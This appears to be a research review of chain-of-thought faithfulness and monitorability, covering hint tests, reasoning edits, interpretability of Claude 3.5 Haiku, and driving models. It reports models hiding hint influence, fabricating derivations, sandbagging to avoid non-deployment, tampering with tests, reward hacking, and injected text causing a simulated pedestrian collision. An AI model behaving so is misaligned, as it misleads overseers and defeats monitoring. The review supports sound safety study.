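They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose written reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Then they applied two other tests to those same cases. The first replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. The second makes the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checks whether its answer without written reasoning changes.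 For the smallest model, unlearning one of the steps changed that answer in at least half of the cases that could be tested.

Reasoning that omits a hint can affect the answer without being a true account of why the model gave that answer. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write a bad argument for C, which then leads it to answer C. Deleting the argument would change the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from the argument why the model was arguing for C.

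Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this route. They gave models the question without the hint, along with the reasoning the models had written when the hint was present. With the professor hint, adding this reasoning made the hinted answer more likely for every small model and task, so part of the hint's effect passed through reasoning that never mentioned it. Jia and colleagues' formula could still count such reasoning as complete, because it does not detect a hint that acted earlier by influencing what the model wrote.

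The text may also contain no obvious error. *Thought Branches* (2025) contrasts a hint that produces plainly illogical reasoning with one that adds a slight bias, which builds up mostly without being mentioned. In the second case, every sentence might be true, and the hint might affect only which facts the model mentions.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and calculated *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If n responses switched to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, then

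faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, the small models' figures hardly rose.

They take the rise as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than truly unfaithful. But this measure, the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint, must rise with k if a model ever mentions it. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its responses would reach 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, at k = 16, while one that mentions it in 0.1% would reach only 1.6%. The curves may therefore differ only because the models mention the hint at different rates. Someone who reads a single chain of thought from the first model has only a 13% chance of seeing the hint mentioned.

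Zaman and Srivastava also suggest that tight length limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. Their experiment doesn't test this, since it gave the models more attempts rather than more room in each one. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, which counts against the suggestion.

Another weakness is the model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint. In their own check, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it detected only 31% of all real mentions. They repeated the two other tests on reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their findings held.

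Barez and colleagues reply briefly that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. They also distinguish omission from falsehood. They call reasoning lossy but not false when it leaves out a shortcut the model took, and actively misleading when a hint drives the answer but the reasoning justifies it on other grounds.

Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that used the value 0.8 and ended at 4. Its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because that value leads to 4. The derivation left out the hint and falsely presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation.

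If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava are right that this doesn't show that the stated steps are false or had no effect. Finding that out takes further work, such as checking the arithmetic, looking at the activations as Lindsey and colleagues did, or changing the steps and rerunning the model. A low rate of mentioning hints therefore doesn't by itself measure how often models give false reasons.

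But their distinction doesn't help an auditor who wants to take silence as evidence that nothing improper influenced an answer. The calculation is the same as for the loan model that rarely mentioned religion. If a model mentions 25% of the hints that change its answers, it is at most 1.33 times as likely to be silent when a hint didn't change its answer as when one did. At the 69.7% rate in Young's study, the ratio is at most 3.3. The real ratios are lower if models also mention hints that they don't follow.

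### Asking the model directly

When a hint affects a model's answer, written reasoning that doesn't mention the hint is incomplete. If someone asks whether the hint affected the answer and the model's reply is no, that reply is false, like the shoppers' denials that the position of the stockings had affected their choice.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, placed an influence in the model's reasoning instead of in the question. They asked three models for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Then they inserted a sentence into the private reasoning, written as if by the model, that gave a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as hatred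 of humans. The share of lists that included the item fell from more than 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the models gave the planted reason 14% to 71% of the time if it was plausible, but only 1% to 18% of the time if it was extreme. Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. These answers go beyond omission because they substitute a different reason, but they aren't quite denials because nobody asked about the planted sentence.

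Some of these rates may be too low. In one place Hao and colleagues write that they asked the question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 lists. DeepSeek-R1 still included the item in 43.6% of the lists with a plausible reason, and for those lists the question makes no sense. If its disclosure rate of 35.3% was calculated with those lists included, the rate for lists that lacked the item could be as high as 35.3 ÷ 56.4, or 63%. For extreme reasons, the same correction raises R1's rate only from 5% to 7%.

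Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, asked a different question and got almost the opposite result. Eleven models mentioned a hint unprompted in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, the models said they had noticed one in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them.

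The evidence for this is weak, partly because asking a model about a hint encourages it to say yes. When Mehta told models to check for hints in questions that had none, the models still reported hints 68.2% of the time. A model can also notice a hint without using it.

Mehta's figures also conflict with one another. Among answers that followed a hint without mentioning it, the study reports that the model later denied noticing the hint in 317 cases (83%) and admitted it in 65. But the study also reports that about 99% of follow-up answers confirmed the hint, which would allow only about 33 denials in the whole main experiment.

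## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Researchers test whether an answer depends on the chain of thought by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too. Reading the reasoning isn't enough, because it can look thorough and have no effect on the answer, or leave out a hint and still shape it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues set out four ways to run this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and many later tests are variations on them. They used a language model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as school science and algebra.

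To test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, researchers deleted everything after a certain sentence and made the model answer from what was left. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra questions. If the answer is the same without the text, the model didn't need the text, but the text may still be true. For example, a lender who has already refused someone for low income and then writes "income too low" is telling the truth.

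Another test is to plant a mistake in the reasoning. One question said that 30% of an imaginary people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer was 7.2%. The researchers had another model change 24% to 20% in the first model's reasoning, and the first model continued from there. It arrived at 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, although the right answer was slightly nearer. So the written step affected what followed. When the answer stays the same despite a planted mistake, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the altered sentence, or it may have used it and corrected the error.

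The researchers also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether models benefit just from the extra computation they do while producing more text. Adding dots did not raise accuracy, so extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit for this model. But dots are an unusual input, and a model could still do hidden computation while writing ordinary sentences. Finally, in a *paraphrase control*, another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy barely changed, so the benefit probably didn't come from a code hidden in the wording. This control can't rule out a bias in which facts the reasoning mentions, because rewording would preserve it.

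Lanham and colleagues meant each test to rule out one kind of failure, and they acknowledge that they could not independently observe the model's real process. The three-dots test that Zaman and Srivastava used treats the result as a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. The result isn't enough to support that verdict, because the lender's letter would fail the test even though it is truthful.

### The direct route from prompt to answer

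Jia and colleagues argue that in good reasoning, information from the prompt should reach the answer only through the reasoning. This property, which their formula I(P; A | C) ≈ 0 expresses, is *completeness*, one of three that they require. Reasoning is *sufficient* if someone who has only the reasoning can predict the answer, which means that the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low. It is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer.

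They call the three properties logically independent, but two of them are connected:

I(P; A | C) ≤ H(A | C)

Most chains of thought end by stating the answer, which leaves hardly any uncertainty for the prompt to remove, so by this formula they look complete whatever they omit. Researchers can't establish from transcripts alone whether the reasoning was necessary. They have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

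Researchers can also intervene on the model's *attention*, the mechanism through which each new word draws on earlier ones. Jia and colleagues block the answer from attending to the prompt, then separately block it from attending to the reasoning. They compare the resulting probabilities with the normal ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

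direct effect = D(normal ‖ prompt blocked)

necessity = D(normal ‖ reasoning blocked)

Suppose a loan model normally gives "refuse" a probability of 90%, but gives it 60% with the prompt blocked and 88% with the reasoning blocked. The direct effect of the prompt is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.23. The same calculation with 88% in place of 60% gives the necessity of the reasoning, about 0.002. This model bases its decision almost entirely on the application, however relevant its reasoning sounds. Blocking the prompt still lets through anything about the application that the model has already encoded on the reasoning side.

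Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The necessity measure ranked the two models in the opposite order. On another task, the direct-effect measure varied with how certain the model was of its answer. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer measures based on *gradients*, which estimate how much the answer would shift if each word's representation changed slightly. These ranked the models as expected, but with only two models, a random ranking would do so half the time. The necessity measure may also be right, since a model can mention hints more often and still depend less on its written reasoning.

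### Easy questions and hard ones

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in one step of a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They used only questions the model had already answered correctly, so a wrong answer usually meant it had followed the error. The table gives the share of continuations that followed the error, with the model's normal accuracy in brackets.

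| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| General knowledge | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors in the written reasoning more often on questions that were harder for them. Difficulty isn't the only influence, though. The DeepSeek model seldom followed the errors, perhaps because its training in reasoning had taught it to check its work.

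Some of these figures are too high. In a random sample of hard-reasoning cases, human annotators found that Gemma had followed the error in 24%, compared with 44% by the automatic method. That was still more than they found for general knowledge (15%) or school maths (0%). The clearest evidence comes from comparing subjects within the general knowledge questions, which all have the same format. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

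Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation they could explain to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. But the kind of error can matter more than that 0.8% makes it seem. On hard arithmetic, Gemma followed 64.5% of altered numbers but only 18.6% of misleading statements.

The low figure for school maths also seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on school word problems collapsed when they put random digits in its working. But they used a different model and scrambled all the numbers before it gave its answer, whereas Jia and Mu changed one step and let the model keep writing, so it could recover. Jia and Mu can't say precisely how often the model recovered by ignoring the error instead of correcting it, because the share of recoveries that the automatic judge counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions.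 The human annotators' readings were closest to the version that gave 89%.

If a model doesn't need its reasoning on easy questions, its answer should be detectable before the reasoning text reaches it. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, tests this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in its paper *Reasoning Theater*. The researchers stopped the reasoning at various points and tried three ways of predicting the final answer. They trained a *probe*, a small program, to predict it from the model's activations, forced the model to answer at once, and had another language model guess from the text so far.

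On easy recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were well above chance from the start, while the model reading the text lagged behind. For one history question, the probe identified the right answer with high confidence before the prompt had ended, yet the reasoning still included a stated need to "recall the term" and several passes over the options. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. A probe might pick up information the model never uses, but the forced answers come from the model itself, so the agreement between the two is good evidence that the model does use it.

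Much of the text on the easy questions was therefore unnecessary. When Goodfire stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, the model wrote 68% less text on general knowledge questions and kept 96.7% of its original accuracy. On the science questions, it wrote 33% less with no loss of accuracy. Remarks such as "Wait" were twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident, but individual remarks didn't reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction, so they are weak evidence of when the answer formed.

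How much the answer depends on the written reasoning also varies with the model's size, because larger models find the same questions easier. Lanham and colleagues found that written reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of a model with 175 billion on seven of their eight sets of questions. This result shows only that larger models depend less on the text, although Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models reason less faithfully.

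Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, checked at each step whether nine models had settled on the answer internally and whether the text had stated it. They counted the answer as settled internally once the activations gave the right answer a probability above 0.3. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In the most common type of mismatch, 58.0% of those detected, the probability of the right answer barely changed while the text still read like deliberation.

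The other 38.1% of steps would not necessarily mislead a reader. A proof can make its conclusion obvious several lines before stating it, and this method would count those lines as mismatches. Goodfire's comparison is fairer because its text reader could predict where the reasoning was heading.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the idle steps do anything. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut the reasoning off at an idle step than when they cut it off at a random step. Idle steps may tend to come late, though, so a cut there could leave more of the reasoning in place. Their other test, which replaced the text of steps, is more convincing. Replacing idle steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

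Across 35 combinations of model and test, they found that reasoning tended to raise accuracy most where the timing agreed least, with a correlation of −0.42, though a single planning test had a large influence on this figure. This result seems to contradict the pattern for hard questions, but the two findings are compatible, since a model can need the first part of its reasoning to find an answer and then keep writing after it has one.

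### Telling which sentences matter

A reader would like to know which sentences did the work. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by restarting a model 50 times from just before each step and 50 times from just after it:

importance = share reaching the original answer from after the step − share reaching it from before

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first changed nothing. The second led the model to a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

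Language models acting as judges identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of what was possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for the task came close to that limit when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer but did poorly when it ended in a right one. Du and colleagues conclude that the text only partly reveals which steps matter.

This measure can miss steps that the answer depends on. If the model would almost always write the same step at a given point, restarting it just before that point produces the step again, so the step's measured importance is near zero. A low score therefore doesn't mean that deleting the step would leave the answer unchanged.

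Sentences that a model didn't write can also affect its answer, as Hao and colleagues showed by planting reasons in models' private reasoning. When the models later gave unrelated reasons for their answers, directions in their activations associated with flattery and deception were strongly active. This suggests a regular pattern but doesn't establish that the models were trying to deceive anyone.

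### Two calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the tests so far, researchers changed the text and observed the answer. Such tests can't show whether the text correctly describes the computation that produced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied that computation more directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They broke the model's activations into *features* and traced how these influence one another. Each feature responds to something a person can often name, such as a number ending in 6. The cases below are ones where the method worked well, and the tracing captures only part of what the model does.

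When asked for 36 + 59, the model uses two routes at once. One estimates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other handles only the last digits and works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. That is how schools teach addition, and it's a correct way to get 95. The account resembles the last-digit route, but it leaves out the rough estimate, and the researchers found no carrying when they traced the computation. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. Like many of the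 explanations Nisbett and Wilson collected, the model's is plausible because it describes how people generally do such things.

They also checked that the last-digit feature does what its name suggests. The same feature was active when the model predicted the publication year of a journal volume. When they replaced "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

The other case is the trigonometry problem in which the model worked backwards from a suggested answer. It had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. Features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 together produced the value its derivation gave for the cosine, 0.8, which is 4 ÷ 5. Weakening any of these features made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers suggested a different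 answer, the derivation changed to end at that answer.

On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and it got the same result whatever the user suggested. When it had to find the cosine without a suggested answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The tracing showed no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing.

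The cosine derivation might well pass a test of necessity. If someone changed 0.8 to 0.6 in the text, the next line would probably give 3 instead of 4. So the written step can affect the answer even though the model chose it to fit the answer. Jia and Mu draw the same distinction for their method, which tests the link from text to answer, not from computation to text.

### Detecting misbehaviour without a full explanation

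In 2025, Emmons and colleagues defended written reasoning by arguing that the known failures came from tasks a model can do without it. As Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) describe the argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, the text in those cases may only justify an answer the model already has. If a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to write out its work where others can read it. In the experiments by Emmons and colleagues that met this condition, detection was perfect or close to it.

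Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* that, for most practical purposes, a model's reasoning needs to be monitorable but doesn't have to be faithful. *Monitorability* is how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a particular property of what the model does, such as whether it is cheating. It depends on the monitor as well as the text, since even faithful reasoning is useless if it's in French and the monitor can't read French.

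The tests need cases where the truth is known. In one, a model gets an impossible programming task, so if its code passes the checks, it must have tampered with them. In another, a model reads in its prompt that it won't be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of cybersecurity, and the monitor looks for signs that it is failing on purpose, such as the line "So choose C to be wrong" in one model's reasoning.

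They score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of bad cases it flags × share of good cases it passes

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did significantly better than those that saw only the actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues also found that they could improve detection by asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning about them.

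The score is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, but anyone who acts on the alarms has to take that frequency into account. Suppose a monitor flags 99% of bad cases and passes 99% of good ones, which gives a score of 0.98. If one case in a thousand is bad, the monitor will flag about ten good cases for every bad one.

Written reasoning can help a monitor detect that a model is failing on purpose, even if it explains the model's answer poorly. A sentence such as "So choose C to be wrong" is strong evidence of deliberate failure because a model trying to answer correctly would hardly ever write it. An explanation would also have to include how the model worked out which option was wrong and what else affected its choice, which the monitor doesn't need to know. The sentence can be good evidence even if it didn't influence the answer, as long as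 it appears mostly when the model is failing on purpose.

Developers may be able to make such evidence more common. Jia and colleagues trained models to repair code, rewarding them for passing visible tests. The models learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs, and after ordinary training their reasoning almost never revealed this. When the researchers let only the reasoning part of each response directly adjust the weights, the models still cheated, but their reasoning revealed it much more often. Training that penalises the content of the reasoning can have the opposite effect.

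Bürger and colleagues show where the argument from necessity fails. They gave language models difficult tasks, such as diagnosing thyroid disease, and selected cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without reasoning. Then they removed one fact about the patient and generated 1,000 or more responses with and without it. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have helped in at least (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20% of the right answers. The reasoning should then include the fact as a reason for the answer at least that often.

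In Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers on average, and a note about a thyroxine query influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never included either as a reason for the answer. Without the reasoning, the model almost never reached that answer, so the reasoning couldn't have been a justification for an answer it already had.

They also tested whether the fact affected the answer by changing the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, cut it off where the answer first settled, and added the fact to the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. So most of the effect came from changes in the reasoning, even though the model didn't credit the fact there.

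These tests covered only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights. The scoring would also give full marks to reasoning that credited every fact in the prompt. But the results show that a model can need its written reasoning to reach an answer without having to mention everything that influences it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. A model may need that many steps to work out how to get past a set of checks, but a patient's sex can influence its diagnosis without being mentioned in the reasoning.

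## Driving models that state a reason and plot a path

Some self-driving systems, called *vision-language-action models*, take in camera images, write a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" and plot the car's path for the next few seconds. The decision is a list of points on the road, so researchers can change the sentence and measure in metres how far the path moves.

Driving models differ in how the written reasoning can affect the path. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with codes that each stand for a small movement of the car, so every movement can depend on the words. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, a language model writes one sentence and a separate decoder computes the path. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes how the decoder reads the internal values that the language model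 stored while it processed the scene and wrote the sentence. ORION's language model answers questions about the scene and passes a summary vector to a planner, which never reads the words. In OmniDrive, the written reasoning and the planner are parallel branches, and the planner receives nothing from the reasoning.

In all the other designs, the path can bypass the stated reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the earlier Alpamayo model, describes a fixed sequence: the images, the car's past motion, the reasoning and the path. Each can depend on everything before it, so the path can depend directly on the images.

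Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning barely changed how well the models planned, but withholding information about the car's motion and its navigation instructions made them plan much worse. They suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't produce the plan. But they compared models trained on different material, and a model trained with reasoning could follow its own text closely even if another learned to plan equally well without any.

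### Changing the reason and measuring the path

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues edited the reasoning of four trained models while keeping the images the same. Adapting tests developed for language models, they deleted the reasoning text, replaced it with dots and line breaks of the same length, swapped in a decision from another scene, or negated the decision using a template. They also had a language model rewrite the decision as a different one, for example changing "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to an instruction to nudge right because of a truck on the left.

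A path may shift slightly after any change of wording, so they also paraphrased each reason and subtracted the effect:

effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

If negating the reason moves the path by 0.8 m on average and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.2 m, the effect of the change in meaning is 0.6 m. An effect near zero means the edit moved the path about as much as a paraphrase did, so the path may still have moved.

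To judge whether such a distance is large, Manalu and colleagues measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. It moved 2.4 to 3.3 m on average, depending on the model and the data. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the camera-blanking effect. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are collections of recorded driving scenes.

| Model and scenes | Deleted | Dots | Swapped | Negated | Rewritten |
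|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 4.4% | −0.7% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to changed meaning. Changing the meaning of ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. These models seem to need some text in the usual place, but its content matters much less. Some of the dots' effect may come from their being unfamiliar input.

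Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its sentence changed the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, while all three changes of meaning moved the path about 14% to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. The model can apparently produce its usual path without the sentence, perhaps because the images already lead to that path, but a sentence that conflicts with the images can change it. Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture, but its path changed strongly only when the decision was rewritten. According to Manalu and colleagues, the main difference between the models is that Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding some of its outputs.

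Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly connected to the driving. For Alpamayo-1.5, the connection may be stronger than the percentages suggest, because they compare the effect of changing the text with the effect of blanking the cameras. Blanking the cameras removes the model's view of the road, while a sentence usually settles a single choice. Suppose a path would have ended 1.5 m to the left, and reversing the sentence makes it end 1.5 m to the right. The path now fully matches the new sentence, but its endpoint has moved only 3 m, about a third of the 9.26 m by which blanking the cameras moves Alpamayo-1.5's endpoint. The rewritten decisions moved it by 2.09 m on average. Camera blanking is therefore a better baseline for comparing edits to one model than for deciding whether the text matters.

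A distance also doesn't show whether the path changed as the new sentence directed. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, recommends checking whether the manoeuvre changed, for instance whether the car now yields, instead of expecting the exact points to match.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did check the direction in a driving simulator. On an empty street, they replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with text about a pedestrian ahead. The model then planned to travel 0.35 m less over the next two seconds, on average. An instruction to accelerate increased the planned distance by 0.08 m. The effects built up as the simulated car kept driving. After 5.9 seconds of text about a car ahead, it had covered 20.1 m less than usual.

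ORION's path also depended on text, but not on its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues took reasoning that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout another drive. The inserted reasoning shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order shortened it in 81.4%. The word "depicts", repeated, shortened it in 90.4%, and its average effect was nearly twice as large.

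The simulator may have exaggerated the text's influence on Alpamayo-1.5, which was trained on real-road data and may have had trouble with simulated images. This concern doesn't apply to ORION, which was trained on data from the same simulator. Still, both models behaved much as they did in Manalu and colleagues' tests on recorded scenes.

Inserted text can also make a driving model hit a pedestrian. Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian on a simulated road and repeatedly inserted text telling Alpamayo-1.5 that the road was clear and it should accelerate. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. Without the inserted text, the model always stopped.

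### Removing the object that the reason names

If a model writes that it is slowing down for a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian from the images should change the sentence and usually the path. Manalu and colleagues tested this with AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. For each scene, they found the object named in the model's reasoning, outlined it in every camera view, and used an image editor to replace it with background. They chose an editor that also removes shadows and reflections, since the red glow of a removed car's tail lights could reveal that the car had been there. They then had the model write a new reason and plot a new path from the edited images.

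The new reasoning consistently stopped citing the removed object, so the text depends on the images. But the path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues found such cases by inspecting the outputs, which doesn't show how common they are.

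A change in the sentence may not have caused the change in the path, because editing the images can affect each separately. It is also easier for a model to stop mentioning an object that has been removed than to describe a scene correctly. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's sentences and judged that 43 gave a reason that the scene didn't support. One of the 43 was an instruction to keep distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

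### Left, right and the bend in the road

Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's unedited reasoning with its own path. In scenes where the reasoning specified left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about the rate expected by chance. ORION's reasoning specified a direction in too few scenes for a useful comparison.

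AutoVLA's stated reasons therefore match its path but have little effect on it. Alpamayo-1.5's reasons do affect its path, but on this measure they fail to describe it. AutoVLA's reasons and path may have a common cause, since the model receives driving instructions as well as images, and an instruction to turn left would shift both to the left. Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason may be only one of several influences on its path, shifting it left while the images shift it right by a larger amount.

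Nguyen and colleagues found the same split with a different measure. They compared the intention stated in the model's text, which was to speed up, slow down or hold speed, with the speed in its planned path. ORION's path matched its text more closely overall, although the meaning of the text didn't influence the path. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches came from timing, because its text continued to include an instruction to slow down after the car had already slowed to a crawl.

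In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) treat agreement between text and path as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful reason. They compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples. After reinforcement learning, the model's paths were often closer to those of human drivers, even where its reasoning had not improved or had become worse.

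On a bend, the side on which a path ends may not be a fair measure of a small nudge. Yu and colleagues describe a scene in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because of a rubbish bin. The path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading, but the lane itself curved right. Within the lane, the car did move left, as it had written, by 1.5 m, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it.

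Yu and colleagues found that this problem is common enough to cause errors in automatic checks. They had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether each of 100 paths from Alpamayo-1.5 carried out the stated manoeuvre. Claude wrongly rejected 15 of the 74 paths that people considered consistent when it was given only positions relative to the car's starting direction, but only four when it was also given positions relative to the lane.

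The human figure of 74 consistent paths in 100 is much better than 71 in 155, but the two aren't directly comparable. Yu and colleagues left out sentences that misdescribed the scene, recommended something unsafe or made no sense, and many of the remaining sentences were about speed or distance rather than left and right. They removed sentences about changing lanes especially often, keeping only 16 of 42.

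Bends also don't fully explain another of Manalu and colleagues' results. The median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's paths differed by only 0.01 m between scenes where it wrote "left" and scenes where it wrote "right", compared with 7.06 m for AutoVLA on DriveLM. Bends in both directions should roughly cancel out over many scenes, so if Alpamayo-1.5 moved in the direction it wrote, the medians should still be some distance apart, perhaps a metre or more. Bends could hide these movements if they tended to run the opposite way. The cars might also have gone round the obstacle and returned to the middle of the lane before the path ended. Measuring each path against its lane throughout would settle this. Until someone does, the evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's text steers its path is stronger than the evidence that it describes the path badly.

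A mismatch between the stated reason and the path can be a useful warning even if nobody knows whether the text affects the path. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 7 of the 26 inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones. These numbers are small, and most mismatches were harmless. A perfect consistency check would still have missed the two unsafe paths that matched their reasons.

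### Why designers accept a loose connection

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, go further and conclude that driving models produce reasoning "in parallel with, rather than upstream of" the path. They tested 13 models on questions about causes in a scene, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, and measured how far each model's path was from the human driver's. Models that answered more questions correctly did not plot better paths (the correlation was only −0.1). But this compares different models, so it can't show whether any one model's path depends on its own reasoning.

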